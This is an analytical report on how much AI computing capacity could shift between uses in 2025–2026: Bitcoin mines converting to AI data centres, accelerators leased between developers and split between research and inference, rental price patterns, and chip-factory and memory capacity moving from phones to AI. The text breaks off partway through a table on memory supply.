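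VanEck's first-quarter figures support a similar conclusion, although VanEck calls the move to AI the proximate cause of the decline. Five companies that are winding down mining (Core Scientific, Cipher, IREN, Keel and TeraWulf) lost a combined 23 exahashes, while the network's quarterly average fell by 78. Riot, Bitdeer and MARA added 19, and the net loss across the 11 companies in VanEck's table was only about 7.

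Most of the rest probably came from the bitcoin price, which fell from about $126,000 in October 2025 to the low $60,000s by mid-2026. Miners measure their income by the hash price, the daily revenue from one petahash (a thousand trillion guesses) per second. It fell from about $55 in the third quarter of 2025 to between $28 and $30 early in 2026. Machines that use 25 joules per terahash (a trillion guesses) need 25 kilowatts to supply a petahash per second, or 600 kilowatt-hours a day. At a hash price of $30, they break even only if electricity costs 5 cents a kilowatt-hour or less, and many miners pay more. ForkLog (2026) reports an estimate by Hashrate Index, Luxor's data service, that 252 exahashes per second of old hardware had gone offline by April. The network's total fell by much less, so newer machines must have replaced much of it.

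Tom's Hardware repeats another explanation, from the news site CoinDesk, that the conflict with Iran raised oil prices and therefore electricity prices. This may have worsened the decline, but it can't have started it, because VanEck dates the network's peak to 11 November 2025 and the American and Israeli strikes on Iran did not begin until late February.

Low mining income also makes owners more willing to lease their sites for AI. When a mine barely covers its electricity bill, the owner gives up almost nothing by closing it, so a rent that would have been unattractive in 2025 becomes worth taking. Core Scientific brought forward its exit from mining by about a year after the hash price collapsed. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) attributes the decline mainly to mining economics and treats AI as a slower, structural change that adds to it, which seems right.

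Later events support this. The network's hash rate was flat in the third quarter of 2026, at about 941 exahashes a second, compared with 940 in the previous estimate, and then grew. The seven-day average passed 1,000 in the week to 22 October, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Hashrate Reclaims One Zettahash As Mining Competition Rebounds* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026) put the 30-day average near 1,100 later that month. These estimates vary because analysts infer the hash rate from how quickly blocks arrive, but the rise is clear. It followed a recovery in mining income. TheEnergyMag's September revenue for the S23 Hyd, a machine rated at 9.5 joules per terahash, implies a hash price of about $41.

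The conversions continued through the rebound. Hashrate Index's estimate for the United States, where most of them are taking place, was 335 exahashes in October, down from 345 in its previous update and 389 a year earlier, according to In Bitcoin We Trust (2026). Other countries made up the difference. The country figures rest partly on assumptions and don't show how much of the American decline was due to AI, but the network can clearly lose American sites without shrinking.

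### How much power could move

Multiplying the network's hash rate by the energy each guess takes gives an upper bound on the power that mines could hand over. At 941 exahashes a second and an average of 18 joules per terahash, the network draws

941 million terahashes per second × 18 joules = about 17 gigawatts

The average of 18 joules per terahash is an assumption, but a fairly safe one. In March 2026 American Bitcoin, one of the few listed miners still expanding, bought machines that use about 13.5 joules per terahash, and machines above 25 were losing money that spring even with cheap electricity. At those two efficiencies the network would draw 13 and 24 gigawatts. *The 2026 Hashrate Contraction* (nicosmid, 2026) provides another check. It puts the Bitcoin network's consumption very close to that of AI data centres, which the International Energy Agency estimated at about 155 terawatt-hours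 in 2025, or an average of 17.7 gigawatts over the year.

AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, roughly what 20 million H100s would draw with their surrounding equipment. Their average consumption over the year was lower because much of the capacity was new and chips rarely run at full power. If every Bitcoin mine in the world became an AI data centre, the mines' 17 gigawatts would increase AI capacity by a little over half. The added capacity could run about 8 million Blackwell chips, equivalent to 20 million H100s, which is as many H100-equivalents as chip designers had sold by the end of 2025.

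Most Bitcoin mining capacity will never convert to AI data centres. Russia and China have about 29% of the hash rate, and American export rules restrict sales of advanced chips to both. Paraguay and Ethiopia have cheap hydropower but few AI customers nearby. Even in the United States, some sites are too small or too often without power. MARA, for example, has put mining containers, which can run on an intermittent supply, at sites of about 10 megawatts.

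Miners can also help a grid by switching off when electricity is short. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, points out that the AI capacity replacing them cannot do this yet. A grid that can supply a mine most of the time may not be able to guarantee the same power around the clock.

The next table converts hash rates into power at 18 joules per terahash. The last two rows use VanEck's company figures for late 2025.

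| Group | Hash rate, exahashes a second | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, end of September 2026 | 941 | 16.9 gigawatts |
| United States, end of September 2026 | 335 | 6.0 gigawatts |
| Six companies leaving mining (IREN, Keel, Cipher, Core Scientific, TeraWulf, Hut 8) | 98 | 1.8 gigawatts |
| Four companies converting in part (MARA, CleanSpark, Bitdeer, Riot) | 176 | 3.2 gigawatts |

If the six companies convert everything and the four convert half, about 3.4 gigawatts of mining power will move to AI, equal to 11% of AI capacity at the end of 2025. The half is a guess, and the total leaves out whatever Core Scientific had converted before late 2025, but it is probably the right order of magnitude. By Epoch AI's power figures, the 33 million H100-equivalents that chip designers might sell in 2026 would need about 28 gigawatts if all were Blackwell chips. The conversions would power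 about an eighth of those chips, and they will take several years to finish.

Mining companies may well build more AI capacity than this, because they also own land and power rights they have never used for mining. IREN has a development pipeline of more than 5 gigawatts, several times the most its mines ever drew, and Core Scientific's partnership with AMD could reach 2.5 gigawatts. Most of that would be new construction rather than converted mines, and it faces the same queues for equipment and labour as any other data centre.

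### Why few sites will go back

A miner that has signed a lease can't return the site to mining when the bitcoin price recovers. VanEck reports typical terms of 10 to 15 years. Hut 8 is converting its Beacon Point campus under a 15-year lease reportedly worth $9.8 billion. Bitdeer's agreement for its campus at Tydal in Norway runs for 16 years, although the tenant can leave after ten.

The mining reward will also fall before most of these leases end, to 1.5625 new coins per block at the 2028 halving. A higher bitcoin price could make up for this, but only until enough new miners joined. The owner of a converted site in Texas who returned to mining would give up a fixed rent for a margin that depends partly on competition from miners using Ethiopian hydropower.

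Owners of mining sites with unusually cheap power have a reason to delay converting them. In May 2026, Cipher was still running its last mine, in Odessa, Texas, because it had a favourable fixed-price power contract. Its chief executive said the mine would close by the end of July 2027 at the latest. TeraWulf has told investors that it will stop mining by the 2028 halving.

Sites would return to mining mainly if a tenant went bankrupt or left early. The switch would be quick, because a hall with power and cooling can hold ASICs again within days of their delivery, whereas Core Scientific needs almost three years to finish converting from mining to AI. At September's prices, the newest mining machines would earn about as much revenue per megawatt-hour as the median lease, but the owner would have to buy them and pay for the electricity.

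## AI chips moving between companies, training and inference

Converting a bitcoin mine takes years, but an accelerator running in an AI data centre can change users much faster. When Anthropic took over Colossus 1 in May 2026, it gained about 280,000 H100-equivalents through a single contract, six times the capacity of the whole Pearl network at the end of that month. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and most of them could in principle go to another tenant or task, which makes them by far the largest pool of capacity that can move.

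### Who uses the running chips

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The range for OpenAI comes mainly from uncertainty about how long after its sale a chip is first used.

The other four developers disclose less. xAI, which SpaceX has since bought and renamed SpaceXAI, is the easiest to estimate because it ran nearly everything in two Memphis data centres whose chip counts are public. The main evidence for Anthropic is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. According to Epoch AI, this may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Google's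 and Amazon's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. The estimate also draws on an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, that held about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

The compute used by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is harder to estimate. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Its chief financial officer has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, which rents out chips and sells access to DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total. That gives DeepMind 1.6 million running H100-equivalents, with a wide range. The estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI laboratory, depends on a similar guess about how Meta divides its chips.

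The table gives the figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026). The last column shows each median divided by 16 million.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
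| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

The September data were broadly similar to May's. The main additions were explicit ranges and figures for DeepMind and Meta, which Epoch AI had previously described only roughly. It has since raised its figure for SpaceXAI slightly, to 635,000.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million. If chips took two quarters to start running, the total would be 12 million and the five would have 51% of it. But the longer lag would also mean that fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips were running, which brings the five down to about 5.6 million, or 47%. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that Epoch AI leaves out of OpenAI's total. These may amount to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, which would add three or four percentage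 points. The five therefore probably had under half of the total, but with the longer lag their share would be close to half.

### What the other chips do

About 10 million H100-equivalents were running outside the five laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's recommender systems and other core products used about 0.8 million, and Google's internal products, excluding DeepMind's, used about 0.7 million. Google's cloud customers rented about another 1.1 million, including some rented by Anthropic that are already in the table.

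Nobody has published a breakdown of the remaining 7 million or more. Epoch AI suggests the users are probably smaller developers of language models, companies that run open models, and developers of image, audio, biology and robotics systems. Most of these users rent their chips, so a richer company can outbid them when their contracts end.

Chips that run recommender systems are less available for other uses than they look. Meta credits these systems with much of the growth in its advertising business, which brings in more than $200 billion a year. *Meta也来卖铲子了* (听雨, 2026) cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's view that Meta may want to make its advertising models ten times as complex. If so, Meta will need new chips for its recommender systems and will not free the ones they already use.

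### Chips that changed users

Meta is the usual example of a company shifting compute towards frontier models. Early in 2025 it said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. That summer it began hiring leading researchers at great expense, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI's central estimates put the share of Meta's running chips used by its AI laboratory at 45% at the end of 2024 and 52% a year later.

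Over the same year, Meta's running fleet tripled from about 0.56 million to 1.72 million H100-equivalents, and the part left for recommenders grew from roughly 0.3 million to 0.8 million. Meta could raise the laboratory's share without taking chips from the recommenders, by sending it more of the new ones. The seven-point rise amounts to about 120,000 H100-equivalents, but the share may even have fallen, since the ranges are 25% to 81% for 2024 and 33% to 81% for 2025.

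Colossus 1 is a clearer case, because the same chips passed from one developer to another. The site has about 200,000 Nvidia Hopper chips and 30,000 Blackwells. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, this mixture made the site poorly suited to training, so SpaceX kept its newer, uniform Colossus 2 for that and leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic for inference. This makes sense, since the faster chips in a training run have to wait at each step for the slower ones. But the headline's claim that the site "couldn't be used" for training is too strong, because xAI built it to train its Grok models.

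When it announced the deal, Anthropic relaxed the limits it had placed on paying customers' use of its Claude models. It paid a high price to get computing capacity quickly, renting Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Spread over Colossus 1 alone, that would be about $6 an hour per H100-equivalent, so the true rate was somewhat lower. A one-year H100 contract had cost $2.35 an hour in March. Google later agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026. That is $11.50 an hour per chip, or about $4.50 per H100-equivalent if they are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes.

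Such high rents give other owners a reason to lease out their chips. Bloomberg reported in the summer that Meta was considering a business called Meta Compute, and 听雨 estimates that 200 megawatts leased on SpaceX's terms would bring in $10 billion a year. SpaceX's contracts run for about three years, but after an initial period either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. On similar terms, Meta could rent out chips now and take them back for its own models a few months later.

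By December 2026 SpaceX, which was renting out hundreds of thousands of chips, also wanted to rent some. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, asked other companies for capacity to run Grok, so that the company could use all the unrented part of Colossus 2 for training. He wanted only GB300s that were already running. The swap is sensible because users' requests can go to several modest sites, but few companies have a well-connected cluster like Colossus 2 to spare for training.

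### How a developer divides its own chips

A company can move chips between its own tasks without a new contract. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It does not disclose how it decides the split, but the table shows how its spending is divided, compared with OpenAI's. The 2024 split for OpenAI comes from dividing an estimated $5 billion for research and development by the reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion.

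| Developer and period | Compute spending | Research, training and internal use | Running models for customers and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | About 74% | About 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | At least 51% | At most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | At least 66% | At most 34% |

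The split of compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic shifted in opposite directions, by 15 to 25 percentage points in a year, without either company cutting spending on any use. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $8 billion, while its spending on inference rose more than fourfold. Anthropic's spending on compute for paying customers rose 2.3-fold, while its spending on research, training and internal use rose about fivefold.

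Anthropic put two thirds of its compute into work that mostly earns nothing until later, even though it says customers consistently wanted more than it could supply. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.3 billion from $2.4 billion of compute for paying customers, nearly $7 for every dollar. An owner who compared current hourly earnings, as the owner of a gaming card does, would have moved chips from research to customers until moving more brought in no extra revenue. Anthropic evidently expects better models to repay the cost, but outsiders can't observe the return on which it bases that decision.

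Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the world's capacity to generate tokens grows three- to fourfold a year while demand for them grows about tenfold. If that continues, developers will have to raise prices, ration users or give inference a larger share of their computing capacity. Models that need less computation per answer can ease some of the shortage, and they are probably one reason Anthropic's serving costs rose much more slowly than its revenue.

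The research part of the budget covers many jobs besides the training run that produces a finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of final runs with all research and development compute at three companies. They used Epoch AI's earlier estimates for OpenAI in 2024, and took total spending for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from documents the companies published before listing their shares. They priced the final runs by estimating how many operations each released model had needed, dividing by the chips' realistic speed to get chip-hours, and multiplying by a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

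Final training runs took 9.6% of the research and development budget at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on a guess about the cost of training its video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. These are shares of spending, and experiments probably leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs may account for a larger share of the computation.

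If OpenAI still spent about a tenth of its research budget on final training runs in 2025, those runs used around 5% of its total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 0.39 million to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during the year, so 5% would be roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents on average. A developer that needs more inference capacity quickly will therefore take most of it from experiments. These vary in size, and the company can postpone many of them without abandoning months of work, though doing so slows progress on the next model.

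Developers find it harder to reassign chips they do not control. When Microsoft uses its chips to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, OpenAI cannot use those chips, even if its researchers are short of compute. Epoch AI estimates that services hosted by Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

### What ties a chip to its tenant

Contracts set the pace of movement between companies. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the rental market by length of contract.

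| Contract | Typical tenant | How soon chips can move |
|---|---|---|
| Under three months, including hire by the hour | Small users; large ones short of capacity | Hours to weeks |
| Three months to about three years | Start-ups, smaller AI developers | When the term ends |
| Four to five years | Frontier developers | Rarely before the term ends |

Frontier developers sign the longest contracts, often for blocks of 50 or 100 megawatts, which hold about 24,000 or 48,000 GB300s. Landlords like these contracts because banks will lend against them. Chips available by the hour are mostly those left over, although a few providers specialise in hourly rental. Longer contracts make up most of the market by value, so prices on public marketplaces cover only a small part of it.

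Chips do not always become available when a contract ends, because tenants often renew. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that tenants were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, in some cases until 2028. When it looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked were sold out. Buyers had also booked all the capacity due to start running before August or September. Some tenants had begun to sublet parts of their clusters, which moves chips to other users before the contract ends.

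Anthropic's commitments show how little capacity a frontier developer can give up at short notice. It has agreed to deals worth about $800 billion, by Tom's Hardware's count. The main one it can cancel freely, starting in early 2027, is its SpaceX contract, which is worth up to $120.5 billion, or about 15% of the total. It owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. In an earlier version of its IPO filing, about 80% of $518 billion in planned spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

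A tenant that must pay for its chips whether or not it uses them saves nothing by giving them up, so it will keep them unless it can sublet them, even if their work is worth much less than the rent. But these contracts fix only which company has the chips, and a tenant such as Anthropic can still switch them from research to inference whenever it likes. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about how much contracted compute a developer will have next year, but much less confident about how much of it will be used for training.

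Cluster size limits how chips can be reassigned, even after a contract ends. An owner can divide a cluster of 50,000 chips among ten tenants, but cannot easily combine ten clusters of 5,000 in different cities into one large training cluster.

SemiAnalysis reports that large language models which use only part of their parameters for each token run best on Nvidia's newest systems, such as racks of 72 GB300s. For training, the older H100 can give the best performance for its price. A developer with both types may therefore be better off running its models on the newest chips and training on the older ones, if the older ones are in a large enough cluster.

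### What rental prices show about substitution

Since the end of 2025, rents for different accelerators have not risen and fallen together in proportion to the work each can do. They would do so if renters could use any accelerator for any job.

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 providers, customers and brokers each month. Most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall, because the newer Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply. But demand grew faster than the supply of Blackwells, and a jump in memory prices made new servers so expensive that some providers postponed buying them.

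According to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which uses figures from the data company Ornn, short-term rents for H100s and for B200s, a Blackwell model, fell as much as 23% below their January level in the first quarter, then began to recover in April and May. The fall is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's report that chips of every kind had almost sold out by March, unless the two sources measured quite different parts of the market.

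By October, rents had risen for every chip Ornn tracks, but by very different amounts. Two articles report the increases since January, both citing an analysis of Ornn's data by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

| Chip | Increase according to Asianet Newsable | Increase according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% |
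| RTX PRO 6000 | 65% | 73% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% |
| A100 | Not given | 9% |

Asianet Newsable describes the range from 9% to 143% as how far rents stood above what they would have been if the chips had lost value steadily over six years. The right-hand column probably mislabels that gap as a price increase, but the order of the chips is the same either way.

The H200 and the H100 are the most informative chips to compare because they differ mainly in memory. By Asianet's figures, the H200's rent relative to the H100's nearly doubled in ten months (2.60 ÷ 1.35 = 1.93). A plausible cause is a shift in demand towards agents, which depend heavily on memory.

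How much does this reveal about renters' willingness to swap one chip for the other? Let s be the percentage by which renters cut their use of H200s, relative to H100s, when the H200's relative rent rises by 1%. This is similar to the elasticity σ, but it describes renters choosing between chips, whereas σ describes owners choosing between uses. Let d be the factor by which relative demand for H200s would have grown at unchanged rents. If the number of chips of each type is fixed, the relative rent must rise until renters want exactly the chips that exist:

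change in relative rent = d^(1/s)

To double the relative rent of H200s, demand for them must have grown relative to demand for H100s by a factor of 1.9 if s = 1, 3.7 if s = 2, and about 700 if s = 10. The last figure is implausible, so the two chips are far from interchangeable to renters. We can't tell from the prices whether s is 1 or 2, because a large shift in demand between close substitutes changes rents as much as a smaller shift between poor ones.

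The assumption of fixed numbers is also doubtful. If AI developers renewed more of their H200 contracts than their H100 contracts, fewer H200s reached the short-term market, which raised the rent there.

Equal price increases would not have proved that chips were interchangeable either, because a general shortage can raise the rents of two chips that nobody would swap. The timing of the increases is better evidence. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, reports that the B200's spot price, for hire at short notice, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in mid-April, while its lead over the H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80. The B200's price therefore rose by 114% and the H200's by 55%. The H200's price jumped at the end of May, and by October it had risen more since January than the B200's. This fits with customers who could not get or afford B200s turning to H200s a few weeks later, but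 a later surge in demand that happened to suit the H200 would produce a similar pattern.

Individual price gaps are a weak guide because the market is disorganised. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* found that in April 2026 private deals for B200s averaged $3.82 an hour, against a listed price of $5.24. The B300 has the same design with more memory, yet it was cheaper than the B200 on most of the 52 days when both chips traded. Renters would not pay less for more memory, so the deals must have differed in length, location or service. Such differences could explain a price gap of about 20%, but are unlikely to explain a doubling.

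### The split in November

SemiAnalysis reported on 4 December 2026 that contract rental prices for B300s and GB300s, Nvidia's newest widely available chips, had fallen 10% in November. For many contracts, this was the first monthly fall it had recorded. Musk replied that SpaceX was seeing large price increases for big blocks of chips with good networks, and decreases for blocks below about 5,000 chips where network speed matters little. If he is right, the price of the same chip depended on the size of the block and the quality of its network, and small blocks were not an adequate replacement for large ones.

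Musk is selling the large blocks, so his account needs a second source. SpaceX's own price list supports half of it. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that in late November the company cut its rates for small Blackwell clusters from $15.00–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12. Before the cut, small customers paid much more per chip than Anthropic and Google. IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026) reports that they paid about the same afterwards. Owners can always divide a large block, so a high premium on small blocks leads them to offer more of those and tends not to last.

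SpaceX's older chips fit Musk's account less well. Anthropic has reportedly decided not to renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, although Musk says the company wants to rent much more from SpaceX in total. SpaceX is offering the cluster to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour per chip, almost a quarter below Ornn's H200 price of $6.53. The discount may reflect the later start, since a tenant signing now for 2027 has to allow for cheaper and better chips by then.

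In China the premium for a better network is small. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* compares two five-year offers for H200 servers in the north-west. Servers linked by InfiniBand, a specialised network for large clusters, cost 132,000 yuan a month each, and servers using RoCE, which runs over ordinary Ethernet equipment, cost 128,000. Some of this 3% difference may be a quantity discount, since the InfiniBand offer was for 64 servers and the RoCE offer was for 256. Even the larger offer is for only 2,048 chips, well below the 5,000 or so at which Musk says network quality starts to command a high price.

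## Factory capacity moving from phones and PCs to AI chips

Switching a factory from phone parts to AI parts increases total AI computing capacity, while renting an existing chip to a different AI company only moves capacity between companies. The number of extra accelerators depends on which parts the factories can spare.

### The three inputs

An AI chip starts as one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. TSMC makes them on wafers, discs 30 centimetres across, using its most advanced processes, called 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. TSMC then joins the dies and the memory stacks on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. Nearly all high-end accelerators use TSMC's version, CoWoS.

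Other products compete with AI chips mainly for logic-chip capacity. Apple's iPhone and Mac processors, Qualcomm's and MediaTek's best phone chips and some of Intel's laptop chips are made on the same 3-nanometre lines as AI chips. Consumer devices hardly use HBM or CoWoS, but memory makers produce HBM from the same supply of DRAM wafers that they use for phone and PC memory.

### What AI chips took in 2025

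In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon had together used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Epoch multiplied the number of chips of each type by the logic, memory and packaging that one chip needs, allowed for faulty parts, and divided by total supply. For Nvidia and AMD it also counted chips and parts still in stock.

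Total supply is the harder part to estimate. Epoch AI estimates wafer supply by dividing TSMC's published revenue for each process by an estimated price per wafer. For HBM, it uses Micron's statement that the market was worth about $35 billion in 2025, and for packaging, it uses analysts' reports of TSMC's monthly capacity.

A later version of Epoch AI's estimate puts the four designers' share at about 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic. Both versions imply that the designers used roughly 400,000 logic wafers. The later one assumes a shorter lag between making the wafer and selling the chip, so it compares those wafers with TSMC's higher output in a later period.

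The shares set a limit on what the four designers could have gained in 2025 by taking capacity from everyone else.

| Input | Four designers' share, 2025 | Most they could have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 10% | 10 times as much |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 15% more |
| High-bandwidth memory | 90% | 11% more |

The research firm TrendForce estimates the four designers' share of HBM at 95%, which would leave an even smaller remainder. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, that remainder also includes idle capacity and errors in the estimates, so the designers could not necessarily have bought all of it.

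Packaging and memory makers expanded output during 2025. TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS packaging capacity, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month to 65,000–75,000, and the four designers' share fell from 99% in the first quarter to 84% in the last. HBM became scarcer even though its market also nearly doubled in value, and the four designers took 97% of it in the fourth quarter. One reason is that newer chips have more HBM for their computing power. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while a B300 has 288 and counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, which works out to about 115 gigabytes per H100-equivalent.

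Some of the HBM supply that American designers gained in 2025 had previously gone to China. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and the share of supply going to buyers other than the four designers fell from 36% that quarter to 15% in the next. The controls therefore gave Nvidia and its American rivals more memory without any extra production, a shift that cannot happen again on the same scale.

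### Three-nanometre wafers in 2026

In 2025 Nvidia's Blackwell chips still used a version of the 5-nanometre process, and Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI chip designers combined. In 2026 Nvidia's Rubin, Google's new TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use the 3-nanometre process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, forecast in March that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

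These percentages are not comparable with Epoch AI's 10%, which covers only accelerators and counts 5-nanometre wafers in the total. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* attributes the whole 86% to accelerators, but Chiam and colleagues also include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. If TSMC kept producing at the rates Epoch AI estimates for late 2025, 60% of its 3-nanometre wafers would be about a quarter of its 3- and 5-nanometre wafers combined. Blackwell chips, which are still made on the 5-nanometre lines, would add to that. AI's share of advanced logic has grown very quickly, but not by the factor of six that comparing 10% with 60% would suggest.

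AI companies can easily outbid phone makers for TSMC's wafers because logic is a small part of an AI chip's production cost. At the end of 2025, logic made up about 13% of component costs and memory 63%, according to Epoch AI. If TSMC doubled its wafer prices, an accelerator's components would cost only about 13% more. TSMC also has reasons to favour AI customers, who drive most of its growth and commit to purchases years ahead, while phone sales are stagnant.

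### A quarter of the phone wafers

Phone makers had ordered 437,000 wafers of 3-nanometre chips for 2026, assuming phone sales would grow slightly. Chiam and colleagues estimated how many accelerators TSMC could make if weak phone sales freed part of that order. Moving 5% of the wafers to accelerators would yield about 100,000 Rubins or 300,000 TPUv7s. Moving 25%, which they call a more extreme scenario, would yield about 700,000 Rubins or 1.5 million TPUv7s.

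A TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Nvidia lists Rubin's peak training speed as 35,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI notes that peak speed usually halves when the numbers are twice as long, so Rubin would reach about 17,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers, or 8.8 H100-equivalents. The last column compares the results with the 33 million H100-equivalents that designers would sell in 2026 if sales grew 2.5-fold.

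| Phone wafers moved | Used for | Extra chips | H100-equivalents | Share of 2026 sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (22,000) | TPUv7 | 0.3 million | 0.7 million | 2% |
| 5% (22,000) | Rubin | 0.1 million | About 1 million | 3% |
| 25% (109,000) | TPUv7 | 1.5 million | 3.5 million | 11% |
| 25% (109,000) | Rubin | 0.7 million | 6.2 million | 19% |

Even the extreme scenario therefore adds only 10–20% to one year's supply. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so 1.5 million more would equal almost two quarters of shipments at that rate.

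The advantage of using the wafers for Rubin shrinks if the chips run agents. By Epoch AI's inference measure, a Rubin does the work of 2.2 GB300s, although its peak speed is about 3.5 times that of a GB300. So 700,000 Rubins would do the work of about 1.5 million GB300s, or 3.9 million H100-equivalents. The gain may be even smaller if the estimate covers only the GPUs, because the other processors in a Rubin system also need 3-nanometre wafers.

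None of these chips could ship without memory and packaging. At 288 gigabytes each, 700,000 Rubins need about 200 million gigabytes of HBM. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that total HBM demand in 2026 is about 4.4 billion gigabytes, so the extra chips would add nearly 5%. That memory could be hard to supply because Nvidia wants Rubin's version, called HBM4, to run at a speed that makers struggle to reach without producing many faulty stacks. In March, Micron was behind its two rivals.

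Packaging capacity is easier to find. Epoch AI's sources expect TSMC's CoWoS capacity to grow from about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to about 100,000 by the end of 2026. TSMC plans this capacity around the number of logic wafers it expects to have, so AI chips could still have to wait for packaging if wafer capacity suddenly moved over from phones. But other companies can take some of the work. Nvidia has used Amkor to package H200s meant for China, and Google and Amazon have started to adopt Intel's rival packaging technique.

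### What a bit of HBM costs in ordinary memory

Although AI uses 90% of HBM, memory makers can shift more production to AI by making HBM on wafers they would otherwise use for ordinary DRAM. This reduces the total number of bits they can make, because one bit of HBM takes about three times the wafer area of one bit of ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4.

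Suppose a factory makes 100 units of ordinary memory and switches a tenth of its wafers to HBM. It now makes 90 units of ordinary memory and 3.3 units of HBM if HBM needs three times as many wafers per unit, or 2.5 if it needs four times as many. Total memory supply falls even though the factory processes as many wafers as before, and buyers of phones and PCs compete for less ordinary memory.

If total DRAM demand in 2026 is roughly 50 billion gigabytes, the 4.4 billion gigabytes of HBM is about 9% of it. If HBM needs three or four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, it takes up 23% to 28% of the wafer area. With total wafer area fixed, making 10% more HBM would reduce ordinary memory output by 3% to 4%.

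Falling phone and PC sales could free factory capacity for HBM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% cut in shipments of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. Converting the freed capacity to HBM would yield only a third or a quarter as many bits.

| Fall in consumer shipments | Ordinary memory freed, gigabytes | HBM from the same wafers, gigabytes | Share of 2026 HBM demand |
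|---|---|---|---|
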